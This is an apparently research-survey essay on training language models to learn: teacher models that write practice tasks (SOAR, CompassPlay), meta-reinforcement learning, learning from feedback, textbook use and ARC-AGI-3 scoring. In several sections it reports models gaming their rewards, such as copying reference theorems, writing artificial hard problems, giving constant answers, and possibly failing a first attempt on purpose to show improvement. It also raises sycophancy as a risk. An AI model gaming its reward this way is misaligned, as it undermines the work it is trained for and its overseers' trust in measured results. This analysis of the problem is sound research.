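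On the main set of questions, the scheduler significantly helped two of six small models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points over more than 50 paired runs each. It tended to help when average predicted success on the candidate questions was below 50%, a rule that held in five of six preregistered tests. Choosing questions near 50% then shifts practice towards easier ones. Aiming for 25% instead removed the benefit in both models, which suggests that the scheduler helps mainly by avoiding questions that the model nearly always fails.

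The scheduler mostly sped up learning. In the two models it helped, it matched ordinary training's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, a much smaller saving than the threefold reduction in steps in the best LILO results. When Singh and colleagues trained one of these models for twice as long, the scheduler's lead shrank to 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. With twice the initial learning rate, ordinary training on random questions also came within half a point of the scheduler in both models.

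## Can a teacher be rewarded for what its student learns?

A teacher that writes its own tasks isn't limited to a fixed list, but its reward has to separate useful tasks from useless ones, such as guessing coin flips.

### Rewarding the teacher for difficulty

Most systems of this kind base the teacher's reward on the student's current success rate. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to write short Python tasks and to solve them. A task might show a program and an input and ask for the output, show the output and ask for a possible input, or ask for a program that fits some examples. Running the code gives the right answer, so people don't have to write or mark anything. If the model solves a task in a share s of its attempts, it earns this reward for having written the task:

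$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues say this reward captures the expected improvement from training on the task, but the formula contains only the current success rate. Unlike p(1−p), the reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the student can still solve occasionally. A task that the student solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves four times earns 0.5. With this method, training only on these Python tasks raised the average maths scores of two Qwen models with seven billion weights each by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

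With longer training, a teacher rewarded for difficulty can start writing problems that don't help its student. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a teacher write practice theorems to help a student prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the teacher's reward depended only on the student's success rate, the teacher drifted towards long, artificial statements, and over 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". These were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help with the targets.

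Bailey and colleagues stopped the drift by having another copy of the model score each statement for relevance and clarity. They wrote this copy's instructions after checking problems from a long test run for flaws, so it mainly penalises faults they had already noticed. It judges whether a problem looks useful but doesn't measure what the student learns from it.

### How SOAR measures what the student learns

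In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward the teacher for the student's measured improvement. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights. One copy is the teacher and the other is the student.

They first needed problems on which ordinary training gets stuck. They had the model attempt each problem in several maths collections 128 times and kept only those that it failed every time. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from a collection called MATH and 1,428 of 4,768 from another called HARP. They used half of each set for training and kept the other half for the final test. Each round of SOAR then works as follows:

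1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and the algorithm splits them into four sets of 64. The teacher's prompt is the same in every round and never includes any of the hard problems.
2. Four copies of the student train separately on each set, for 10 updates with eight problems each.
3. Each trained copy attempts the same 64 hard problems, which come from the training half.
4. Each set earns the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the student before training. All 64 problems in the set receive this reward, and the teacher trains on it.
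5. The algorithm discards the trained copies, and the next round starts from the same student as before.

In symbols, if θ stands for the student's weights before training and θ′ for the weights of copy j after training on set k, the reward is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \mathrm{Acc}(\theta'_{k,j}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta)$$

The student's training is the inner loop and the teacher's is the outer loop. Short training runs on the same problems can end differently, so the algorithm trains four copies of the student on each set and averages their results. If the runs are independent, this halves the standard deviation. The reduction matters because the gains are small. One more solved problem in one copy raises the set's reward by only 1/256, or about 0.004.

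All four sets share the same baseline, so it cancels out of the teacher's update. The baseline still matters for deciding when to replace the student with a better one, which Sundaram and colleagues call promotion. When the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, the algorithm takes the best set and makes the copy with the median score the new starting student. Choosing the median copy instead of the best one makes a lucky result less likely to decide the promotion. A gain of 0.01 is less than one extra problem out of 64, but it is an average over 48 training runs.

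After a promotion, the teacher earns reward only for improvements beyond the new student's level. In one run on HARP, the teacher's reward dropped after each promotion because its old problems had become less useful, then rose again once it found better ones. Students earned at most four promotions in up to 200 rounds.

### What the teacher's problems achieved

The researchers then trained new students on the hard training problems together with problems from the teachers. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that these students solved at least once in 32 attempts. The promotion problems are the 128 to 256 problems in the sets that led to promotions.

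| Training problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems and 128 from a difficulty-rewarded teacher | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems and 128 from a SOAR teacher | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Hard problems and promotion problems | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

The original model scores above zero because, as Sundaram and colleagues point out, a problem it failed 128 times isn't necessarily impossible. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times, and about the same chance of solving it at least once in the next 32 attempts. The students also remained weak. With a single attempt per problem, accuracy on MATH was 0.5% for students trained only on hard problems and 1.6% for those trained with the SOAR teacher's problems.

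The fairest comparison is between the two rows with 128 problems from a teacher, since the promotion problems come only from runs with several promotions. The SOAR teachers did better on both collections, but the results varied a lot. On MATH, the standard deviation was 3.7 points for their students and 7.5 for students of the difficulty-rewarded teachers. One of the three difficulty-rewarded teachers produced little or no progress in its students, while others wrote very useful problems. Three teachers are too few to show how often such failures happen.

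The difficulty-rewarded teachers also wrote more repetitive problems. A set of 128 of their problems scored about 11 on a measure of how many truly different items a collection contains. The SOAR teachers scored between 32 and 35, close to the untrained model's 35.

The SOAR teachers' problems helped students more than the difficulty-rewarded teachers' problems did, even though the SOAR teachers' answers were usually wrong. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check samples of the problems, and it found correct answers for only 33% of the promotion problems, compared with 56% of those from the difficulty-rewarded teachers. About 64% of the problems in each group made mathematical sense. The researchers conclude that for a student who is stuck, clear and varied problems matter more than correct answers. However, they didn't compare right and wrong answers to the same problems, so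 the wrong answers may still have done some harm.

Learning to teach didn't make the teacher better at solving the hard problems itself. Its problems did help on OlympiadBench, a third collection that had played no part in its rewards. The promotion problems from HARP raised the share of hard OlympiadBench problems solved within 32 attempts from 6.9% to 12.0%.

The main drawback is the amount of computing required. Each round includes 16 student training runs, so 200 rounds require 3,200 runs. Each experiment used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a small model. Giving students four times as many attempts at the hard problems, without a teacher, raised the MATH result only from 9.6% to 12.4%. But that used far less computing than SOAR, so it doesn't show what students could have achieved without a teacher if they had used as much computing as SOAR.

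### Estimating the gain without training the student

One way to save this cost is to test the student right after it reads the teacher's material, without training it. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give the teacher both a problem and its solution and ask it for an explanation. The reward is higher when the explanation makes the solution more probable in the student's eyes, so to speak: the student network assigns more probability to its words. The obvious shortcut is to repeat the solution in the explanation. To discourage this, Cetin and colleagues subtract a penalty for steps that the student would find improbable from the problem alone. (Tutors that talk with a student face a similar temptation, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) finds that how learning is measured decides whether the reward favours teaching or telling.)

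*CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates what the student would learn from a task by comparing two gradients. The student's loss on a problem is higher when the student assigns a lower probability to the correct solution. The gradient of this loss points towards higher loss, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Let g be the gradient for a new task and L_ref the student's average loss on a set of reference problems with known solutions. A training step of size η on the new task changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg. The benefit for the reference problems is the drop in their loss:

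$$U = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g)$$

If the step is small, the loss changes almost in a straight line, and its slope is given by the reference gradient, g_ref:

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

Substituting this into the first equation leaves

$$U \approx \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the new task should also help with the reference problems.

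The inner product has a weakness as a reward, because it also grows with the size of the task's gradient. Suppose that a student has only two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4). Task A has the gradient (4, 3) and task B has (30, 0). The inner products are 24 for A and 90 for B, although A's gradient points in almost the same direction as the reference and B's doesn't. *CompassPlay* therefore divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

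$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The cosine is 0.96 for A and 0.60 for B. But it estimates only whether training would move the student in a helpful direction, so a task that would barely change the student can score as high as one that would change it a lot.

In a test with one run per version, the cosine scored higher than the inner product over the last quarter of training, by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in maths. The inner product was ahead in maths until about step 160 of 200, so a shorter experiment would have favoured it.

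### What gradient alignment gained, and at what cost

The main experiment used a Qwen coding model with seven billion weights as both teacher and student. The tasks were the same kinds of Python task as in *Absolute Zero*. The reference set contained 32 maths problems that the teacher never saw. A task could qualify for the alignment reward only if the student solved it in some but not all of eight attempts. The scores are average percentage accuracies over the last quarter of training.

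| Teacher's reward | Coding | Maths | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The first row is a single run and the others are averages of three. Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths. In maths, the difficulty reward did no better than giving the teacher no reward.

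Gradient alignment had two advantages in this comparison. Its reward used solved maths problems, which the difficulty reward did not have, so some of the gain in maths may come from that information. It also used a third more computing. After 60 GPU-hours, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other in both subjects, and after 69 GPU-hours gradient alignment led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths. The runs with the difficulty reward ended soon afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the final lead would have remained if both methods had used the same amount of computing.

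*CompassPlay* also includes a comparison with SOAR. No public code was available, so the researchers wrote their own version of SOAR and ran it once, for 20 rounds. The run used 109 GPU-hours, and the model's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% in coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% in maths. This is weak evidence about SOAR's quality, because the version differed from the original in five ways, including the algorithm that trained the students, and the original teachers trained for 170 to 200 rounds. The comparison is better evidence of how little information SOAR gets for its computing. Each round needed 16 training runs, which produced only two to four different rewards for 256 problems, whereas gradient alignment gives every eligible problem its own score.

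### When the teacher copies the reference

In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* used the 3,323 Lean theorems from Bailey and colleagues' work, this time without a separate reference set. The teacher received a theorem that the student had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The reference gradient came from the student's proof of the original theorem.

This made copying the best strategy. If the new theorem and its proof are the same as the original, the two gradients are identical and the cosine is 1, the highest possible reward. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies, compared with less than 1% from round 40 onwards under the difficulty reward. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% were identical to the original except for names and spacing. The reward was close to its maximum even though the student was practising what it could already prove.

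SOAR had run into the same problem in early experiments, where the teacher was given example problems and often copied them. SOAR therefore leaves examples out of the prompt, so its teacher learns about the hard problems only through its reward. In the coding experiment, *CompassPlay* also kept the reference problems out of the teacher's prompt and didn't need a separate measure against copying.

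For Lean, the researchers kept the original theorem in the prompt and multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) \times (1 - J)$$

J is the number of different symbols and words that appear in both theorems, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two theorems share 20 of their 25 different symbols and words, J is 0.8 and the teacher keeps a fifth of the reward, and if one theorem is an exact copy of the other, J is 1 and the teacher gets no reward.

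With this factor, close copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. The student needed only 93 rounds to prove as many target theorems as it did in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, which saved 40% of the computing (2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652). But it finished only slightly ahead, with 2,031 theorems against 2,010, because by then progress was so slow that proving a few more theorems took many rounds. Each method ran only once, so the difference of 21 theorems could be due to chance.

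Rewarding the teacher only for novelty led to 7.9 fewer proved theorems than the difficulty reward, averaged over rounds 15 to 115. The combined reward led to 13.6 more, and even the version that mostly copied led to 3.1 more. The novelty factor also compares only wording, so a teacher could in principle still earn a high reward by restating the same theorem in different notation.

### Can a grounded reward prevent collapse?

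Making a teacher's reward reliable doesn't help much if the tasks are faulty. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied this by varying three parts of the training of a Qwen model that wrote Python programs and then predicted their output.

The teacher's reward was always 1 − s, where s was the student's success rate, measured against either the program's real output or the output the teacher had claimed. The student was rewarded either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its own other answers to the same task. An optional filter restricted training to programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice.

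The researchers repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The last two columns show the share of correct predictions after training. Before training, that share was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the simple language.

| Teacher's reward uses | Student's reward uses | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
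| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every training run with the filter improved and every one without it collapsed, even when both rewards used the real output. Without the filter, the teacher wrote programs whose output can change each time they're executed, for example because Python doesn't always print the items of a set in the same order, so the student had no stable answer to learn. A student with the agreement reward also earns the maximum by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong.

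Surprisingly, these students collapsed faster when the teacher's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues suggest that a teacher rewarded this way writes cleaner programs, which makes the student's answers more likely to all agree.

They conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, but the results in the simple language support this less clearly. There, without the filter, students whose reward used the real output stayed near their starting level, and only those with the agreement reward got clearly worse. The filter seems to matter because it ensures that every Python task has one definite answer, which the simple language guarantees by itself.

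It can be hard to judge how much harm a filter does by letting some faulty programs through. In runs with the claimed output and the agreement reward, admitting 20% of the faulty programs barely affected final accuracy (0.65 instead of 0.67), but admitting 40% reduced it to 0.004. Admitting even 5% did harm when it began after 150 steps of strict filtering. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for the run that kept the strict filter.

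These experiments don't test SOAR directly, because none of them rewarded a teacher for measured learning. SOAR has no filter for correct answers, and most of its answers were wrong, yet its students didn't collapse. One likely reason is that SOAR discards almost everything its students learn. A bad set of problems affects a student copy for only a few updates, and a copy replaces the starting student only after the teacher's problems have improved results on real problems. This requirement partly replaces a filter, because it tests the effect of the problems instead of their answers.

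### Checking a teacher's changes against later learning

A teacher can also benefit from this kind of check without earning any reward. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5, a much larger model than the student, as a teacher with fixed weights. Every 10 training steps, the teacher read records of the student's successes and failures and revised the advice in the student's training prompts. For example, when a student kept putting away only one of two objects, the teacher added a strategy for finding the second. The student received no advice in the final tests.

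Before using new general advice, the system tested it on tasks held out of training. It measured the student's success with the new advice, with the old advice and with no advice, and the teacher then decided which to keep. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93.9% success with the full method and 79.8% without this check. The student did better than that with ordinary reinforcement learning and no teacher, reaching 86.7%.

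However, this check measures how well the student does with the advice in front of it, not what it learns. Advice that solves the task for the student could pass easily and teach it nothing. The system therefore left general advice out of at least half of the student's practice. When the researchers included it every time, success fell to 86.0%.

They also tested the effect on learning directly. At several points between steps 20 and 80, they made three copies of the student and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the revised advice, one with the old advice and one with none. The copy with the revised advice did best every time. All three copies started from the same weights, so the advice most likely caused the differences. The same comparison could supply a reward for training a teacher, but every reward would require extra student runs, as in SOAR.

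## Can a model be rewarded for learning within a single episode?

SOAR needs thousands of student runs because its students learn by changing their weights. A learner can also improve by remembering earlier attempts, and it can show that improvement within one long episode. A trainer can then reward the improvement without training extra copies.

Meta-reinforcement learning commonly trains a model to learn within a single long episode, made up of several attempts at one unfamiliar task. The model's memory carries over between attempts while its weights stay fixed, and its reward is the total over all the attempts. The trainer then clears the memory, updates the weights and moves on to another task. Learning from one attempt to the next is called the inner loop, and the weight updates are called the outer loop.

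### Why the total rewards fast learning

Suppose a task allows five attempts, each scored from 0 to 1. Agent A knows one safe method and repeats it. Agent B spends its first attempt finding out how the task works. The last two rows show what happens if B learns slowly or fails the first attempt on purpose.

| Agent | Scores | Total | Last attempt | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
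| B | 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, learning slowly | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, failing on purpose | 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Because B explores, it scores 0.3 less than A on the first attempt but 1.1 more over the other four. Only a reward for the total is lower when B learns slowly. A reward for the last attempt is the same for all three versions of B, which is reasonable if the early attempts are harmless practice and speed doesn't matter. A reward for the difference is highest when B fails on purpose.

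To see why a poor start doesn't pay under the total, write $m_i$ for the score on attempt i of n:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i = n\,m_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n}(m_i - m_1)$$

The second term adds up the gains over the first attempt. If the learner lowers its first score by 0.2 and leaves the others alone, the gains grow by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, but the first term falls by 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The learner loses exactly the 0.2 it threw away. (A separate bonus for improving on a first answer can upset this balance.)

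Whether exploring earns more reward depends on the number of attempts and the discount factor. With only two attempts, A would earn 1.0 and B 0.9. With five attempts and a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt, B leads by 0.03, but with a factor of 0.5, B falls behind A.

The total also rewards prior knowledge. An agent that already knows the task and scores 0.9 on each of five attempts earns 4.5 without learning anything. The total (the area under the learning curve) equals the average score times the number of attempts, so it is a success reward for a longer episode. It favours learning only when the agent can't know in advance what the task requires.

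### RL² and the second walk through a maze

The approach goes back to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which used slow reinforcement learning to produce a fast learner. The agent was a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal state that can serve as memory. At each step, the network received the new observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal for whether the attempt had ended. It kept its internal state between attempts at the same task and reset it for each new task. Maximising the total reward is equivalent to minimising regret, the reward lost compared with an agent that knew the best strategy from the start.

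Duan and colleagues first trained the network on slot machines with unknown payout rates. With five machines and ten pulls, it collected an average reward of 6.7, against 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strong method designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained on recordings of that method's choices, so it could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

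In another experiment, the agent had two attempts to find a target in a small maze, seeing only what was in front of it. In 1,000 mazes it had not trained on, its successful walks averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. It reached the target more than 99% of the time on both attempts, so the success rate alone would have shown almost none of this learning. Attempts beyond the two used in training didn't help further. The third to fifth took 43 to 44 steps, and the agent sometimes seemed to forget where the target was.

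### Giving a language model three attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) applied the idea to a Qwen model with four billion parameters. The model had up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, it wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and the note and the record of the attempt stayed in its prompt. The reward from the next attempt also trained the note-writing.

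Each episode ended at the first success. The discount factor was 0.6 per attempt, so a success that earned 1 on the first attempt would earn 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved with the percentage solved by the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Meta-RL, first attempt | Meta-RL, within three |
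|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In two of the three tasks, the meta-trained model started worse than the ordinary one and finished well ahead. This isn't baseline lowering, because failing the first attempt always reduces reward. In Minesweeper, weighting each success by when it came gives 0.60 for the meta-trained model and 0.54 for the ordinary one, so the later gains outweighed the weaker start. Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to exploration, and the meta-trained model did try a wider variety of moves. It also practised fewer first attempts, because each update used eight sequences of up to three attempts per task instead of 24 separate attempts. This may explain part of the weaker start.

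Giving later attempts more weight didn't always help. The best discount factor was about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop but 0.9 for Minesweeper, where early clicks reveal information. Performance also depended on what the model kept in memory. In Minesweeper, it solved 69.5% of games within three attempts with only the records, 74.4% with records and notes, and 80.5% with only the notes. The main drawback was that training took about twice as long, because the attempts at a task have to run one after another.

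The trained model also adapted better to some kinds of task it had not been trained on. After training on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld, it succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks with two objects, compared with 36.0%.

### Learning from a teacher's comments

A failed attempt often tells a learner little about what to change. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, therefore added a teacher that comments on each wrong answer. Teacher and student can be the same model, because the teacher's only advantage is that it sees the correct solution. Training works as follows:

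1. The student answers a maths problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the student earns 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher points out the mistake without giving the answer, and the student tries again.
4. If the student runs out of turns, it earns 0.

Reinforcement learning then updates the student's weights. The teacher receives no reward for the student's progress.

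This reward has no stated discount for late answers, so a right answer on the last turn earns as much as one on the first. A poor start neither raises nor lowers the reward if the student recovers, so the student could use its first answer just to get a hint. The results don't suggest that it did. Training Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model this way improved its first answers about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning grew with each further turn.

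The larger experiment trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of maths problems. On a separate set of hard applied maths problems, the trained model nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro after several turns of feedback. It also improved in other subjects. In these tests, a teacher still commented on wrong answers, and performance was measured by the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary RL | RL with feedback |
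|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Two-thirds of the average gain came from the language puzzles. The model trained with feedback beat both other versions on seven of ten further tasks, which had several turns but no teacher. Its average score on the ten tasks was almost five points higher than the untrained model's. Scores rose from 75.0 to 87.5 on maze navigation and from 53.0 to 72.0 on a word-grouping game, but fell from 21.3 to 18.7 on code editing.

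A teacher that gives away the answer would make any student look like a good learner. In tests of existing models, Klissarov and colleagues checked the teacher's comments for leaked answers with a text search and a second model, which together flagged 0.3% of cases. Comments can still contain much of the solution without stating the answer. This matters less when comparing students, because they all get such help. In the published examples, the untrained model often repeated its wrong answer word for word after a precise correction, while the trained model revised its approach.

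Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that such training also encourages sycophancy, in which a model agrees with people even when they are wrong, but they leave it to further study. The teacher always had the solution, so the student had little reason to learn when to reject a correction. A test with deliberately false comments would show whether the student had learned to evaluate feedback or merely to follow it.

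They also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. The student could then criticise its own answers, and it improved more over several turns from its own criticism than from the comments of a teacher that knew the solution.

### Consulting a textbook

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Rafailov's proposal of a model that studies a textbook. The researchers collected 5,183 proof exercises from 158 mathematics textbooks and removed the exercises and their solutions from the text. Their model, with 35 billion weights, could view a book's table of contents, search for keywords and read whole sections while it worked on a proof. A second model reviewed the finished proof eight times against the hidden solution, and the proof counted as correct only if it passed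 every review.

The reward for an attempt was

$$R = r + \beta\,b$$

Here r is 1 for a correct proof and −1 for an incorrect one. The bonus b is 1 if the proof is correct and the model successfully used the book at least once, and 0 otherwise. The weight β fell from 1 to 0.25 during training. A correct proof therefore earned 2 at first and 1.25 at the end if the model had used the book successfully, and 1 throughout if it had not.

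Most of this reward is for success. The bonus requires the model to open the book but not to learn from it, so a model that already knows a proof can collect the bonus by reading any section. In group-relative training, if all eight attempts at a problem are correct and four used the book, a pure success reward gives no signal. Adding the full bonus gives the four attempts that used the book an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5, so on problems the model can already solve, the update teaches it only to consult the book.

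Another part of the method comes closer to rewarding learning. A frozen copy of the original model rates each use of the book, based on whether the text gave new and relevant information and how the next step of reasoning used it. Redundant or irrelevant reading gets 0.5, and everything else gets 1. Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 and four rounds of equal length, one of them redundant. The redundant round then gets 0.625 and the others 1.125. The average is still 1, so the ratings shift credit between rounds without changing the attempt's total credit.

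The following comparison shows that the bonus was justified. Accuracy is the percentage of correct proofs across all test exercises.

| Reward during training | Accuracy | Attempts that used the book |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.5 | 36.9% |
| Correct proof only | 74.9 | 6.7% |
| Correct proof and bonus | 77.0 | 79.9% |
| Correct proof, bonus and ratings | 79.5 | 58.4% |

Rewarding only correct proofs made the model much better at proofs, but it almost stopped using the book. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model needed the book less as its own ability improved. Providing a textbook and rewarding success were therefore not enough to make the model study. The bonus kept it reading but improved accuracy only modestly.

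### Separating learning from prior knowledge

The rise from 51.5% to 79.5% combines better use of the book with better proof-writing. To separate them, Kong and colleagues also tested the original and fully trained models without a book. Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 71.7%, so 16 of the 28 points appeared without the book. The other 12 points came from a change in the book's effect on accuracy. Having the book lowered accuracy by 4.2 points before training, perhaps because the model used the search tools badly, but raised it by 7.8 points after training.

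Much of that 7.8-point gain depended on material close to the exercise. The model scored 75.2% with a different book on the same subject, and 74.6% with the original book minus the exercise's section and the four sections on each side. Removing nine sections from elsewhere in the book made no real difference (79.8%). The books kept their proofs of general results, so the model may sometimes have adapted a nearby proof instead of learning a method. But even without the nearby sections, it scored about three points higher than with no book.

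Another check is to test the model on subjects left out of training, since it can't have memorised their exercises there. Kong and colleagues left out all the probability and statistics books, and accuracy on the exercises in those books still rose from 56.8% to 86.7%. Memorised training exercises can't explain this gain, but the model may have known a lot of probability from its original training, so the control without a book is still necessary.

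This control could also serve as a reward, based on the difference between a model's accuracy with the book and without it. The model could then increase its reward by doing worse on the attempts without the book.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning in few actions

When a task has no separate learning material to remove, a tester can measure how much experience the learner needs. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, does this with unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the results the ARC-AGI series' first formal measure of learning efficiency. ARC Prize compares a person's first run with a model's first run, so that memory of an earlier run doesn't count as learning.

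ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* bases the score on the number of actions. For each completed level,

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions by the human baseline}}{\text{actions by the model}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1.15. The human baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players (the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even). A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. The score therefore measures how much a model learns from each action, not how much computing it uses.

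A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose a model needs twice the baseline's actions on the first two of five levels and matches it on the rest. Its score is 12.75/15, or 85%. If it is equally slow on the last two levels instead, its score is 8.25/15, or 55%. Some early exploration therefore lowers the score relatively little, as long as the model later uses what it has learned. Wasting actions on purpose never raises the score. A model can't make up for unfinished levels by being fast, because completing only the first four of five limits the game's score to 10/15, or 67%.

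ARC Prize's scoring was originally stricter, using the second-best human on each level as the baseline and limiting the level score to 1. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person 14, a model that took 20 would have scored 0.25 under the old rule and would score 0.49 now. Comparing scores from before and after the change requires some care, but the change can't explain the size of the improvement during 2026.

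ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 3, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote the rules of each game in a compact symbolic form and used them to plan its moves. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also in an adapted set-up, in results released on December 4.

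The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses. The adapted one preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using the two settings described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up even with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard one at maximum effort. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same dependence on the set-up. The learner within an episode is therefore the model together with its memory, and a score describes only that combination.

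Agents can do well by keeping simple notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize contest, which required systems to run offline on limited hardware. The entry's agents tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions. They saved confirmed rules, reusable scripts and rejected guesses in files, without updating any weights on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results.

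The score can't show which of two models learned faster if both reach 100%, although their action counts can still differ. It also doesn't subtract what a model knew beforehand, so it measures learning only if the games are unfamiliar. If a trainer used the score as a reward, a model may finish a game quickly because it remembers the rules from earlier training, so the trainer would need a steady supply of games with new rules.

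## Will a learner do badly at first so that it can show improvement?

Rewarding a model for its total score over all attempts gives it no reason to fail the first one, but doesn't reliably teach it to improve on that attempt either. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini models answer a maths or coding problem, then review their answer and write a second one without being told whether the first was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the maths test problems on the first attempt and only 41.4% on the second, because it often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both answers but didn't widen the gap between them, and the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

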